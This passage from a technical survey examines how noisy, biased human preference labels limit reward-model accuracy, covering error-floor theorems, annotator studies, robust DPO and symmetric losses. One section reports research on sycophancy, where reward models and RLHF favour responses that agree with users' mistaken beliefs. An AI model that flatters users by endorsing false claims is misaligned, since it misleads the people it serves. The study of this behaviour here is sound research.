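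If the assumption fails, some noisy excess risk remains at every sample size, and the oracle inequality divides it by κ. The earlier choice between "pick the longer response" and "pick the shorter response" is an example. The RSS was 0.2 where the shorter response was better and 0.9 where the longer one was, so no pair had zero RSS, but neither rule could match the annotators everywhere. ERM's choice had a noisy excess risk of 12 points. With κ just below 0.2, the inequality gives a bound of 60 points, which equals the clean excess risk of that choice.

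Restricting the model class can also help. If a reward model can't distinguish group 3 from group 1, it learns one rule for both. Because group 1 is much larger, that rule picks the better response in both groups. The model's clean excess risk is then zero, although its noisy excess risk is two points.

With the constants filled in, the upper bound is too loose to be useful for a typical reward model. The paper's bound on ERM's noisy excess risk is 16√((V log n + 2V log 2 + 4)/(2n)). A linear reward on 4,096 features can have a VC dimension of 4,096. With a million comparisons, the bound is about 2.8, although no error rate can exceed one. The theorem shows how the error depends on ε, κ and n, but does not predict its size.

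### An experiment with deliberately reversed pairs

An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows the effect of zero-RSS pairs in practice. To simulate noise that depends on the content, they scored each pair on features such as response length and reversed the label whenever the score passed a threshold. The label was therefore certain to be wrong on those pairs and unchanged on the rest, so ε is roughly the share of labels reversed.

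They then trained a one-billion-parameter language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry log-loss directly to the language model, without a separate reward model. The table gives the model's accuracy on clean test pairs from HH_Golden, an easy dataset on which it was almost always right when trained without noise.

| Labels reversed | Accuracy on clean pairs | Loss compared with no reversal |
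|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | |
| 10% | 93.5% | 5.4 points |
| 20% | 83.5% | 15.4 |
| 30% | 73.3% | 25.6 |
| 40% | 58.6% | 40.3 |

As the share of reversed labels rose from 10% to 30%, accuracy fell by about ten points for each additional ten points of reversed labels, and at 40% the loss matched ε. If every pair's label had been flipped independently with a probability of 40%, the error floor would have been zero.

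Xu and colleagues' own method, which assumes that flips depend on features of the pair and estimates that dependence, stayed above 98% throughout. This is consistent with Theorem 1, which covers methods that use no information about the noise beyond ε and κ.

### When signal fades gradually

In real data there is unlikely to be a clean break between strong and weak pairs. If the RSS takes every value down to zero, a developer who uses a fixed κ has to count some learnable pairs in ε. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose a smooth margin condition:

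P(RSS ≤ κ) ≤ C·κ^α + ε for every κ > 0.

Here ε covers only the pairs with zero RSS, and a larger α means that fewer pairs have a weak but positive signal. Putting the condition into the oracle inequality gives a bound of ε + Cκ^α + δ/κ. A small κ reduces the middle term and raises the last one. The best compromise makes κ proportional to δ^(1/(1+α)), and since δ shrinks like 1/√n, the bound becomes

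ε + Õ(n^(−α/(2+2α))),

which is Theorem 3. ERM achieves this rate without knowing α. The paper has no matching lower bound, so the true rate could be faster.

| α | Rate at which the bound approaches ε | Labels needed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | n^(−1/6) | 64 times as many |
| 1 | n^(−1/4) | 16 |
| 3 | n^(−3/8) | 6.3 |
| No weak positive signals | n^(−1/2) | 4 |

The Bradley–Terry model suggests which row applies to reward models. If the clean label always names the response with the higher true reward, a pair with reward gap Δ has an RSS of 2σ(|Δ|) − 1. The RSS is 0.05 at a gap of 0.1, 0.46 at a gap of one and 0.91 at a gap of three. For small gaps it is about half the gap, so α = 1 if the share of pairs with a gap below t is proportional to t. The floor is zero under this model, but the guarantee approaches it slowly.

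Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, studied a related problem, in which a learner has examples from a source whose label probabilities differ from the target's. Their relative signal exponent γ relates the two margins, where a margin is the distance between a label's probability and 1/2. If the target's margin is m, the source's is at least of order m^γ, in the same direction. They prove that n source examples are about as useful as n^((2β+d)/(2γβ+d)) target examples, where d is the number of features and β measures how smoothly the probabilities vary. With γ = 1, a source label is as useful as a target label, up to a constant. With γ = 2, β = 1 and d = 2, a million source labels are about as useful as 10,000 target labels. Noisy labels can therefore favor the correct answer on every pair and still be much less useful than clean ones.

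### An estimate from image labels

Zhu and colleagues estimated the RSS for real human errors using CIFAR-10N, a set of small images that people sorted into ten categories. In its "Worst" label set, an image gets a wrong label if any of its three annotators gave one, and 40.21% of the labels are wrong. They trained one linear classifier on clean labels and another on the noisy ones, both using features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. They then used the classifiers' predicted probabilities as estimates of the clean and noisy posteriors to calculate the RSS on test images.

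They conjecture from these estimates that at most about 4% of images have zero RSS. The rest of the distribution fits under a curve of the form Cκ^α + ε, as the smooth margin condition requires. So the most common noisy label appears to have been correct on nearly every image, even though two in five labels were wrong.

The estimate depends on how well both classifiers fit. Some of their disagreements may be mistakes that more noisy labels would correct, in which case the true share is smaller. But the classifiers use the same features, so they may also make the same mistakes, and an image that both misclassify in the same way counts as having a positive signal.

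Clean labels were essential because the classifier trained on noisy labels estimates only η̃, and η̃ alone is always compatible with an RSS of one everywhere.

The contrast between 40% and 4% does not carry over to preference data. With ten categories, wrong labels can spread over nine alternatives, so the correct label can remain the most common even if annotators choose it only 30% of the time. A preference pair has only one alternative, so if annotators choose the better response 30% of the time, the pair's RSS is zero. If one response is certainly better in every pair and 40% of labels are wrong, the share of pairs with zero RSS can be anywhere from zero to 80%. It is zero if the errors are spread evenly across pairs, and 80% if annotators are evenly split on four fifths of the pairs and always right on the rest.

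### The missing estimate for preference data

Nobody appears to have published a pair-by-pair estimate of the RSS for human preferences between language-model responses. Xu and colleagues estimate flip rates for individual pairs, but they check these estimates against the flips they introduced themselves.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) provides the closest evidence, comparing how different pools of annotators judge the same pairs. The MultiPref dataset contains 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of those pairs. In the MT-Bench dataset, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of the 246 pairs where each group was unanimous.

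If a developer defines the clean label as the experts' view, these look like pairs on which training on crowd labels would give the wrong answer. But two people per pool are too few to establish which response a pool tends to prefer. Suppose there are no ties and each annotator in both pools has an 81.6% chance of choosing the better response on every pair. When both pools were unanimous, they would still choose opposite responses 9.2% of the time, even though no pair would have zero RSS.

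Jha calls the 9.2% a floor because unanimous pairs tend to be easier, and reports a range of 2.5% to 29.8% under different rules for split pools. The 2.5% seems to come from dividing the same set of about 265 reversed pairs by all 10,461 comparisons instead of by 2,885. The 29.8% comes from a rule that resolves every split between A and B in favour of A. Neither figure is corrected for chance, so the share of zero-RSS pairs could be lower than 2.5%.

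The reversals also left the ranking of the six language models in each dataset unchanged, whichever pool's labels Jha used. Errors on individual pairs can cancel when a leaderboard averages over them. But a reward model learns from individual pairs, so a stable leaderboard is weak evidence that the model's training labels tend to favor the better response in each pair.

The RSS is easier to estimate when the correct answer is known by construction. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had a language model write two long factual responses to each prompt and then planted errors in one. Three annotators judged every pair. When they did not call a tie, they chose the response without planted errors 76.83% of the time on average.

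With η = 1 for the accurate response, the RSS on each pair is twice the share of annotators who choose that response, minus one, or zero if the result is negative. The average share of 76.83% could mean that every pair has an RSS of 0.54, which would give an error floor of zero. It could also mean that annotators are always right on 77% of pairs and always wrong on the other 23%, which would give a floor of 23 points.

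Counting the pairs on which all three annotators chose the response with planted errors would be enough to show whether the annotators' mistakes are spread evenly across pairs or concentrated on the same ones. Ignoring ties, this would happen on about 1% of pairs if the mistakes were spread evenly, and on 23% if all annotators were wrong on the same pairs.

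## Are real annotator errors the harmful kind?

Annotator errors put a floor on a reward model's clean error only if there are pairs on which most annotators would choose the response that a better-informed standard rejects. Finding such pairs requires several votes per pair from the kind of people who label training data, and an independent standard such as a checked answer. Neither disagreement alone nor scattered wrong votes show that such pairs exist.

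An average is sometimes enough to show that the majority of annotators fails to favor the better response on some pairs. Suppose one response in every pair is certainly better, and annotators choose it a share s of the time on average. They choose it more than half the time on any pair where the majority is right, so at least a fraction 1 − 2s of the pairs must have a wrong majority or an even split.

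For the two robotics datasets described earlier (s = 40% and 45%), this means that at least 20% and 10% of pairs, respectively, had no correct majority. For the *JudgmentBench* lawyers who saw a lengthened weaker document (s = 43.7%), the minimum is about 13%. These estimates don't account for sampling error, and they assume that the programmed reward and the intended quality levels are correct.

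### Crowds against experts and checked answers

Many published checks are of single votes. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a site where researchers vote on answers to scientific questions, reports that its developers reviewed 133 community votes and judged 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 (9.0%) wrong. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), human choices matched an automatic correctness score on 41 of 57 untied comparisons (72%). Both results are compatible with a floor of zero, because the wrong votes may be spread thinly over many pairs.

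*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a more specific kind of error. In 48% of conversations where the median expert found a response dismissive, at least one crowdworker found it validating or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. This suggests that crowdworkers miss something experts see, but it doesn't show that a majority of them made this error.

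The clearest example of opposing majorities comes from creative writing. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports 150 comparisons of excerpts by trained writers with excerpts by prompted language models. A majority of experts preferred the human text for quality in 82.7% of comparisons, and a majority of lay judges did in 44.0%. If both groups judged the same pairs, their majorities differed on at least 38.7% of them. But the lay figure is close enough to 50% that the lay judges may have had no preference either way.

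A larger study suggests that general readers do lean slightly towards AI text. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) collected 10,920 judgements from 28 readers with graduate training in writing and 516 general readers. With prompted models, the trained readers strongly favoured human text for quality. General readers chose the AI text in 50–62% of trials, depending on the model. They barely agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.08, against 0.41 for trained readers), but their average lean was statistically clear. A reward model trained on enough of their labels would learn that lean, even though each label is almost random.

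Whether experts and lay judges disagree also depends on which texts they compare. When *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* repeated the test with models fine-tuned on particular authors, the preference for human text dropped to 37.8% among experts and 31.1% among lay judges, so both groups mostly preferred the AI text.

For general preference data, the best comparison is still between MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers, but the experts are an unreliable standard. Jha found that the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time. Expert and crowd labels also differed about as often when the two language models were close in quality (48.1% of items) as when they were far apart (51.4%). Under the Bradley–Terry model, disagreement should shrink as the quality gap grows. The lack of such a decline may mean that the two pools apply different criteria, although the gap between two models is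 weak evidence of the gap between two particular responses.

### Annotators who reward agreement

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. If annotators favor responses that agree with the user, their noise is asymmetric, because they err less often when the user is right and more often when the user is wrong.

The bonus for agreeing with the user does permanent harm only where it is larger than the true difference in quality, as with the bonus for length in the earlier Bradley–Terry example. Suppose the user is wrong and the correct response is better by one unit of reward. If the false answer gets a bonus of 0.6 units for agreement, 40% of annotators choose it, and with a bonus of 1.4 units, 60% do.

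Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define a statistic for this bias. Take a prompt that expresses a false belief. Let y₁ be a random response that endorses the belief and y₀ a random response that corrects it, both drawn from the language model before preference training. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the mixed-pair bias statistic is

B(x) = E[log(P(y₁ preferred to y₀) / P(y₀ preferred to y₁))],

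the average log-odds by which annotators favour agreement on that prompt.

Theorem 4 assumes that some set of rewards reproduces the annotators' preferences exactly. Under this assumption, the learned reward is higher on average for agreeing responses if and only if B(x) is positive. This is because each log-odds equals the difference between two rewards, so the average log-odds equals the average reward gap.

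Theorem 5 allows for an imperfect fit. If all choice probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted probabilities are wrong by ε on average, the reward gap is at least B(x) − ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the reward is guaranteed to favour agreement when B(x) exceeds about 0.22, which corresponds to a preference of about 56 to 44 on every pair.

The statistic B(x) is an average for a prompt, whereas the clean-error floor depends on individual pairs. If the correcting response is always better, a positive B(x) means that the majority is wrong on at least one pair, but the majority can also be wrong when B(x) is negative. For example, if 60% of annotators favour agreement on nine pairs out of ten and 99% favour correction on the tenth, B(x) is about −0.1, but the majority is wrong on 90% of the pairs.

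Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models rather than measuring B(x) in annotators. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several responses, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. The higher scores for agreement may come from the annotators, but a reward model that cannot identify the correct answer could also produce them.

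Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at the human choices themselves, using a language model to judge how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

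| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, since agreeing with a valid claim is usually right. The +23.4 for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is more worrying. If the less agreeable response were always better for those claims, the rule for averages would imply that at least 23% of the untied pairs lack a correct majority.

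That condition probably fails on many pairs. A gentle correction scores as more agreeable than a blunt one on the grader's seven-step scale, but preferring the gentle version isn't a mistake. The two responses also usually come from different models, so they differ in many ways besides agreement. Using a stricter yes-or-no measure, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that preferred responses in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to agree inappropriately.

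Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because that person may share the mistake. Chatbot Arena works this way, and it has by far the largest gap on invalid moral claims. But the three datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions.

Other studies find that people like agreement, but don't show that this leads most annotators to prefer the worse response. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compares preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the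 problem.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many annotations express no real preference. One annotator in PRISM scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, the same annotator's scores for similar prompts differed by at least 15 points in 36% of cases.

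Purely random answers are symmetric noise, so inconsistency does lasting damage only if it pushes many annotators in the same direction.

Two pairs of PluriHarms prompts, each making the same request in different words, show the difference. For a question about finding software vulnerabilities, 22% of annotators gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were almost equal (48.2 and 49.3). For a request to override a nuclear reactor's controls, 24% did, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Individual annotators were about equally erratic on both pairs, but the wording shifted the average only in the reactor pair.

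The paper is best known for reporting that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority vote on whether a prompt is harmful, with 50 as the cut-off, for 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues describe repeatedly drawing panels of five annotators and comparing the majority from all annotators with the majority from each half of the pool. Using only the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, or 28 of 150. If so, removing the inconsistent half flipped about 11% of prompts.

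A flip shows that the result depends on who votes, but it doesn't show which result is correct. The more consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and no independent standard establishes that they were right. The measure of inconsistency also favours them. It compares the spread of an annotator's scores within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread of that annotator's scores overall. Someone who distinguishes mild privacy requests from serious ones will therefore look less consistent than someone who rates them all as very harmful.

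A shift in ratings also does not necessarily change which response an annotator prefers. An annotator who is 13 points more lenient towards both responses in a pair will still choose the same one.

### What guidelines and search tools change

If annotators err because they lack knowledge, better tools should change their labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* tested this by having the same annotators label three similar sets of preference pairs under different conditions. The researchers then trained a reward model on each set and averaged its scores over several benchmarks.

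| Annotators saw | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting model, no new labels) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for the pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines and language models, under a strict protocol | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before relabelling, models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided annotation could be chance. The gain from the full protocol is too large to be chance, and it is the best evidence here that ordinary annotation conditions reduce a reward model's accuracy.

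This result is a benchmark score, not a measure of how often the majority of annotators is wrong, so it is not evidence of an error floor. With a fixed number of labels, a tool that cut symmetric flips from 30% to 10% would also produce a better model. To tell whether the tool reduced symmetric flips or corrected wrong majorities, a developer could collect many unaided votes on each pair and count how often the aided label contradicts their majority.

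Another result in *Skywork-Reward-V2* is more consistent with a persistent error. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the reward model over its starting point, whereas adding curated pairs kept improving it. Reversing the labels that the curators had rejected improved it further. If the uncurated labels had contained only symmetric noise, they should have improved the model somewhat. But the uncurated pairs came from dozens of public sources, and language models had labelled many of them, so the result is weak evidence about human annotators.

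### Annotators under strain

Working conditions could also bias many annotators in the same direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional comfort.

In their model, a share f of labels comes from annotators in such a state, which raises their probability of choosing the comforting response by δ. The overall probability then rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels does not remove this shift. A shift of this size would reverse the majority only in near-ties, where the comforting response would otherwise have won between 47% and 50% of the votes.

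All of this is a proposal. The values of f and δ are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk measured no change of state in preference annotators. The evidence they cite on psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Their planned pilot study would compare three versions of one language model on 200 prompts, but only to test whether their measures of comforting language are reliable. Testing their most direct prediction, that the preference for comfort grows with exposure, would require records that only AI companies and their contractors hold.

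### Is there a clean label at all?

So far, a majority has counted as wrong when it contradicts a better-informed standard. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that no single standard fits everyone. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, neither group is mistaken, but a model trained on the pooled labels serves the minority badly.

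The split over creative writing may be of this kind. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes a group of mostly lay readers who value readability and varied vocabulary, which may explain why they often like AI stories that experts reject. Calling their choices errors means adopting the experts' taste. Experts sometimes disagree with each other too, and *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats their disagreement as something to explain, not merely as bad data. *Search Arena* (2025), which collects votes on AI systems with web search, does not call the preferred response correct, because only the user knows what the prompt was for.

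The objection is much weaker when users want an answer that can be checked. A person who asks about a tax deadline wants the real date, so a majority that prefers a confident answer with the wrong date is mistaken by its own standard. Preference datasets contain questions with and without checkable answers, so a developer has to say which standard applies to which pairs.

One answer to the objection is to define the clean label by the preferences of a stated population. Let g(x) be the share of that population who prefer A. If the clean label is the preference of a random member, then η = g. If annotators are a random sample of the population and report their own preferences, then η̃ = g as well. The labels then contain no noise in the theorems' sense, however much people disagree, and the clean-error floor is zero. If the clean label is instead the majority's choice, the minority's votes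 count as flips. Their rate is below one half wherever there is a majority, so the floor is again zero.

A skewed pool of annotators restores the floor. Suppose the population has two groups, the first making up a share w of the population and a share v of the annotators, and let g₁ and g₂ be the shares within each group who prefer A. Then

η̃ − η = (v − w)(g₁ − g₂).

In Gârbacea's example, 60% of users always want direct answers. If only 45% of annotators come from that group, most labels favour qualified answers. The reward model then learns the minority's preference and is wrong for 60% of users instead of 40%, an excess risk of 20 percentage points. More labels from the same pool of annotators will not reduce that excess.

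The formula also shows that the damage is limited. The skew has no effect on pairs where the two groups agree. On other pairs, a reversal can happen only if η is closer to one half than to η̃, so the excess risk on a pair is at most 2|v − w|, or 30 points in this example. This bound applies when the target is a random member's choice. If the target is the majority's choice, each reversal counts as a full error.

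Real annotator pools are probably skewed. Gârbacea cites evidence that preference datasets over-represent English-speaking, Western and educated people. Even Arena voters, who judge responses to their own prompts, are not a random sample of all users, because voting is voluntary.

The theorems are much less informative when the target is each person's own preference, because the input x does not include the user. When users split 60–40, even the Bayes classifier is wrong for 40% of them, yet its excess risk is zero by definition. That 40% error counts as unavoidable in the theorems, although a model that also took the user as input could avoid it.

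In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimate how much it helps to know the user's tastes. They fitted a model of those tastes to 115,396 Arena comparisons and simulated systems that choose among ten language models' responses. A system that used only the prompt beat the best single model 54% of the time, and one that also used the user's tastes beat it 65% of the time.

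In principle, a developer could apply the theorems to personal preferences by adding the user to the input. A flip would then be a vote that doesn't match what that user really wants. But a user usually votes on a given pair only once, so the model has to infer the user's tastes from other choices, and a consistent mistake looks the same as a taste. Fradkin and colleagues find that users differ widely in how much weight they give to accuracy, as judged by a language model. Some who give it little weight may not care about accuracy, while others may care a great deal but fail to notice the errors. Both groups would cast the same votes, but a model trained on them would have a clean-error floor only for the second group.

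## Can any other method do better with the same noisy labels?

A method could improve on plain ERM by learning the annotators' majority choices from fewer labels, or by correcting those choices where they are wrong. Learning theorists have recently found methods that do the first, and several training methods for preference data are designed to do the second.

### Learning faster from the same labels

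In agnostic learning, a learner picks a model from a class, using labels of any quality, with no separate clean target. Let τ be the error rate of the best model in the class on fresh labels of the same kind. For a reward model trained on annotators' choices, τ is at least the disagreement floor. With n labels and a class of VC dimension d, ERM's error rate exceeds τ by at most a constant times √(d/n), with high probability. No method can improve on the √(d/n) rate across all problems.

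*Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) shows that another method can beat ERM when τ is small. Leaving out lower-order terms, ERM's excess error is at most of order √(τd ln(1/τ)/n), while no method can guarantee better than order √(τd/n). The paper proves that, over a wide range of τ, the extra factor of √ln(1/τ) is unavoidable for any "proper" learner, meaning one that must output a model from the class.

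In the proof, the inputs are about d/τ separate points. A is the correct answer on all of them, but every model in the class picks B on exactly d points. A proper learner, which must choose a model from the class, does best to pick B on the d rarest points, but it can judge rarity only from its sample. With so many points, some ordinary ones show up unusually rarely in the sample by chance, so the learner picks B on the wrong ones. A learner that could choose a model outside the class would answer A everywhere.

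Hanneke and colleagues also give a method that avoids the extra factor. It looks for two nearly optimal models that often disagree. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of labels and they disagree on 4% of inputs. Exactly one is wrong on each disagreement, so both are wrong on 8% of inputs, and the error rate where they agree is only 8.3%. The method repeats this step on the inputs where the models agree, then trains one model for the easier inputs that remain and another for the disagreements.

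For preference data, the gain is small. On Lv and colleagues' research reports, the lowest possible error against a single expert is between 17% and 29%. If τ is in that range, √ln(1/τ) is between 1.1 and 1.3, and the unknown constants could easily outweigh that gain. The factor reaches 2.6 only when τ is 0.1%, far below the disagreement in ordinary preference data.

The 2024 method's bound still had a factor of ln⁵(n/d) in a lower-order term. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, August 2026) removed that factor, so its bound matches the lower bound at every τ, up to a constant.

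The paper's learner builds on a rule that predicts one hidden label from all the others. The rule treats each possible labelling of the n inputs as a corner of a cube, and each edge joins two labellings that differ on one input. Every edge is given a direction in advance. When one label is hidden, the others narrow the possibilities to the two ends of an edge, and the rule predicts the label at the end the edge points to. The number of mistakes on a labelling is therefore the number of edges that point away from its corner. The paper proves that some choice of directions keeps this number below k + 120√(dk) + 7,202d at every corner, where k is the number of mistakes the best model makes on that corner's labelling.

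The rule shows what is possible, but the cube has 2ⁿ corners, so the rule is not a practical way to train a reward model. The constant in the final bound is 200 million. With d = 4,096, a million comparisons and τ = 25%, the bound on the excess error is about seven million, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed one.

*Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) covers a case closer to preference data, where near-ties are uncommon. Its condition limits near-ties in the same way as Luo and colleagues' assumption, and a larger α again means fewer of them. The condition also requires the class to contain the Bayes classifier for the labels. A 2006 guarantee bounds ERM's excess error by a constant times ((d/n) ln(n/d))^(1/(2−α)), and the lower bound is the same without the logarithm.

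The paper closes this twenty-year-old gap with a proper learner called MERIT, which divides the inputs into regions with similar noise levels, then picks a model from the class that meets a separate error limit in each region. For a million comparisons and d = 4,096, the logarithm is 5.5, so ERM's guarantee requires roughly five or six times as many labels as MERIT's, ignoring constants.

### Why a faster learner keeps the same floor

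All three papers measure error against the kind of labels the learner trained on. If f̃* is the noisy Bayes classifier, the clean excess risk of any model f splits into two parts:

R(f) − R(f*) = [R(f̃*) − R(f*)] + [R(f) − R(f̃*)].

For a flexible model that learns to match annotators, the first bracket is the clean-error floor, which depends on neither the number of labels nor the learning method. The new methods reduce only estimation error, by bringing the second bracket to zero faster.

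On some pairs, faster learning increases clean error. In group 3 of the invented population, 70% of annotators choose the long wrong answer, so a model that followed a single vote on such a pair would be wrong 70% of the time. A model that followed the majority of 15 votes would be wrong 95% of the time.

A method can get below the error floor only by contradicting the majority on pairs where the majority is wrong. The labels can't identify those pairs, because different sets of correct answers can produce identical labels. A method can choose between those sets by adding an assumption about the noise, but that assumption could be wrong.

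### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label flips with the same known probability ε, below one half. They adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO) by replacing the loss on each comparison with

[(1 − ε) × loss on the recorded label − ε × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε).

The corrected loss, averaged over the random label flips, equals the ordinary loss on the clean label. Suppose the model scores the better response one unit higher, so the ordinary loss is 0.31 on the clean label and 1.31 on the reversed one. With a flip probability of ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.02 when the label is right and 1.65 when it is wrong. The average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31.

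For a simplified language model with a linear score, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for the correction that is 1/(1 − 2ε) times as large as with clean labels, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. Matching the clean-label guarantee therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, or 25 times as many when 40% of labels are flipped.

In the main experiment, a language model completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive they were, which served as the true reward. The researchers flipped 40% of the training preferences at random. After 1,000 training steps, robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while plain DPO on the flipped labels reached 0.88. When they trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, the correction raised the average reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

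A later comparison found no such benefit. Nishimori and colleagues gave robust DPO the true flip rate and used it to train models on two public preference datasets with 40% of labels flipped. The models' responses won 79.7% of comparisons with reference responses on one dataset and 55.2% on the other. With plain DPO, the win rates were 79.6% and 55.5%.

Robust DPO also can't get below the clean-error floor. If the flip rate is constant, the clean posterior is

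η = (η̃ − ε)/(1 − 2ε),

which is above one half exactly when η̃ is. The correction therefore changes how strongly a flexible model prefers a response, but not which response it prefers. In group 3, where η̃ = 0.3, a correction with ε = 0.2 gives η = 0.17, so the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Trying several values of ε, as developers do when they don't know the flip rate, doesn't help either. In two worlds with identical labels, the same value looks best in both.

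### Losses that constant flips cannot distort

The method of Nishimori and colleagues, SymPO (Symmetric Preference Optimization), needs no flip rate. It uses a symmetric loss, for which the loss ℓ(z) at a reward gap of z and the loss ℓ(−z) at the opposite gap always add up to the same constant K. If labels flip with probability ε, the average loss is

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

Under a symmetric loss, label flips at a constant rate below one half rescale the expected loss and add a constant, so the ranking of any two models stays the same. Log-loss is not symmetric. A label that contradicts a five-unit reward gap has a log-loss of 5.01, compared with 0.99 under the sigmoid loss σ(−z), which is symmetric and never exceeds one. A few wrong labels can therefore strongly affect a model trained with log-loss.

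The researchers tested this with pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit had the higher reward. They flipped some of the labels in a set of 10,000 pairs, then trained a small network on the set for 100 passes. The table gives the percentage of new pairs in which the network ranked the larger digit higher.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
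| Log-loss | 89.8 | 73.9 | 66.2 | 58.3 |
| Sigmoid (symmetric) | 91.2 | 85.6 | 80.9 | 68.8 |
| Ramp (symmetric) | 92.2 | 86.8 | 82.2 | 70.8 |
| Unhinged (symmetric) | 77.7 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 61.6 |

The sigmoid and ramp losses, which are symmetric and bounded, did much better than log-loss when many labels were flipped. The unhinged loss is also symmetric, but it is linear and unbounded, and it did worse than log-loss until about 20% of labels were flipped. So symmetry alone doesn't make a loss good for training.

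The differences were smaller for a language model trained for one pass on 20,000 comparisons. On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, the sigmoid loss had a win rate of 60.7%, compared with 55.5% for plain DPO. But it was also three points ahead with no added flips, so only about two points of that lead can be due to the flips.

Symmetric losses have another advantage, which does not disappear with more data. According to the paper's Theorem 2, the reward with the lowest average loss orders all responses correctly if the better response wins most comparisons in every pair. The theorem covers any loss, including log-loss, that favours the more probable label when the prediction for each pair can be set separately. However, a reward model gives each response a single number, so its predictions for different pairs can't be set separately, and the theorem fails for log-loss.

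In an original counterexample, annotators compare three answers to one prompt. They prefer answer 1 to answer 2 in 55% of comparisons, answer 1 to answer 3 in 80%, and answer 2 to answer 3 in 99%. If every pair is equally common, the best log-loss fit reproduces each answer's expected number of wins. Answer 1 has 0.55 + 0.80 = 1.35 expected wins and answer 2 has 0.45 + 0.99 = 1.44, so answer 2 gets the higher reward, although annotators prefer answer 1 more often when comparing the two.

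The sigmoid loss avoids this error because spreading the three rewards far apart in the right order brings the average loss on every pair close to its minimum. ERM that counts errors would also find the right order. In this case, another method does better than the usual reward-model training with the same labels, but it does so by following the majority more closely.

For the same reason, SymPO can't correct a wrong majority. Its proof assumes that flip rates don't depend on the responses, and Nishimori and colleagues leave noise that varies between pairs to future work.

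### Learning which labels to reverse

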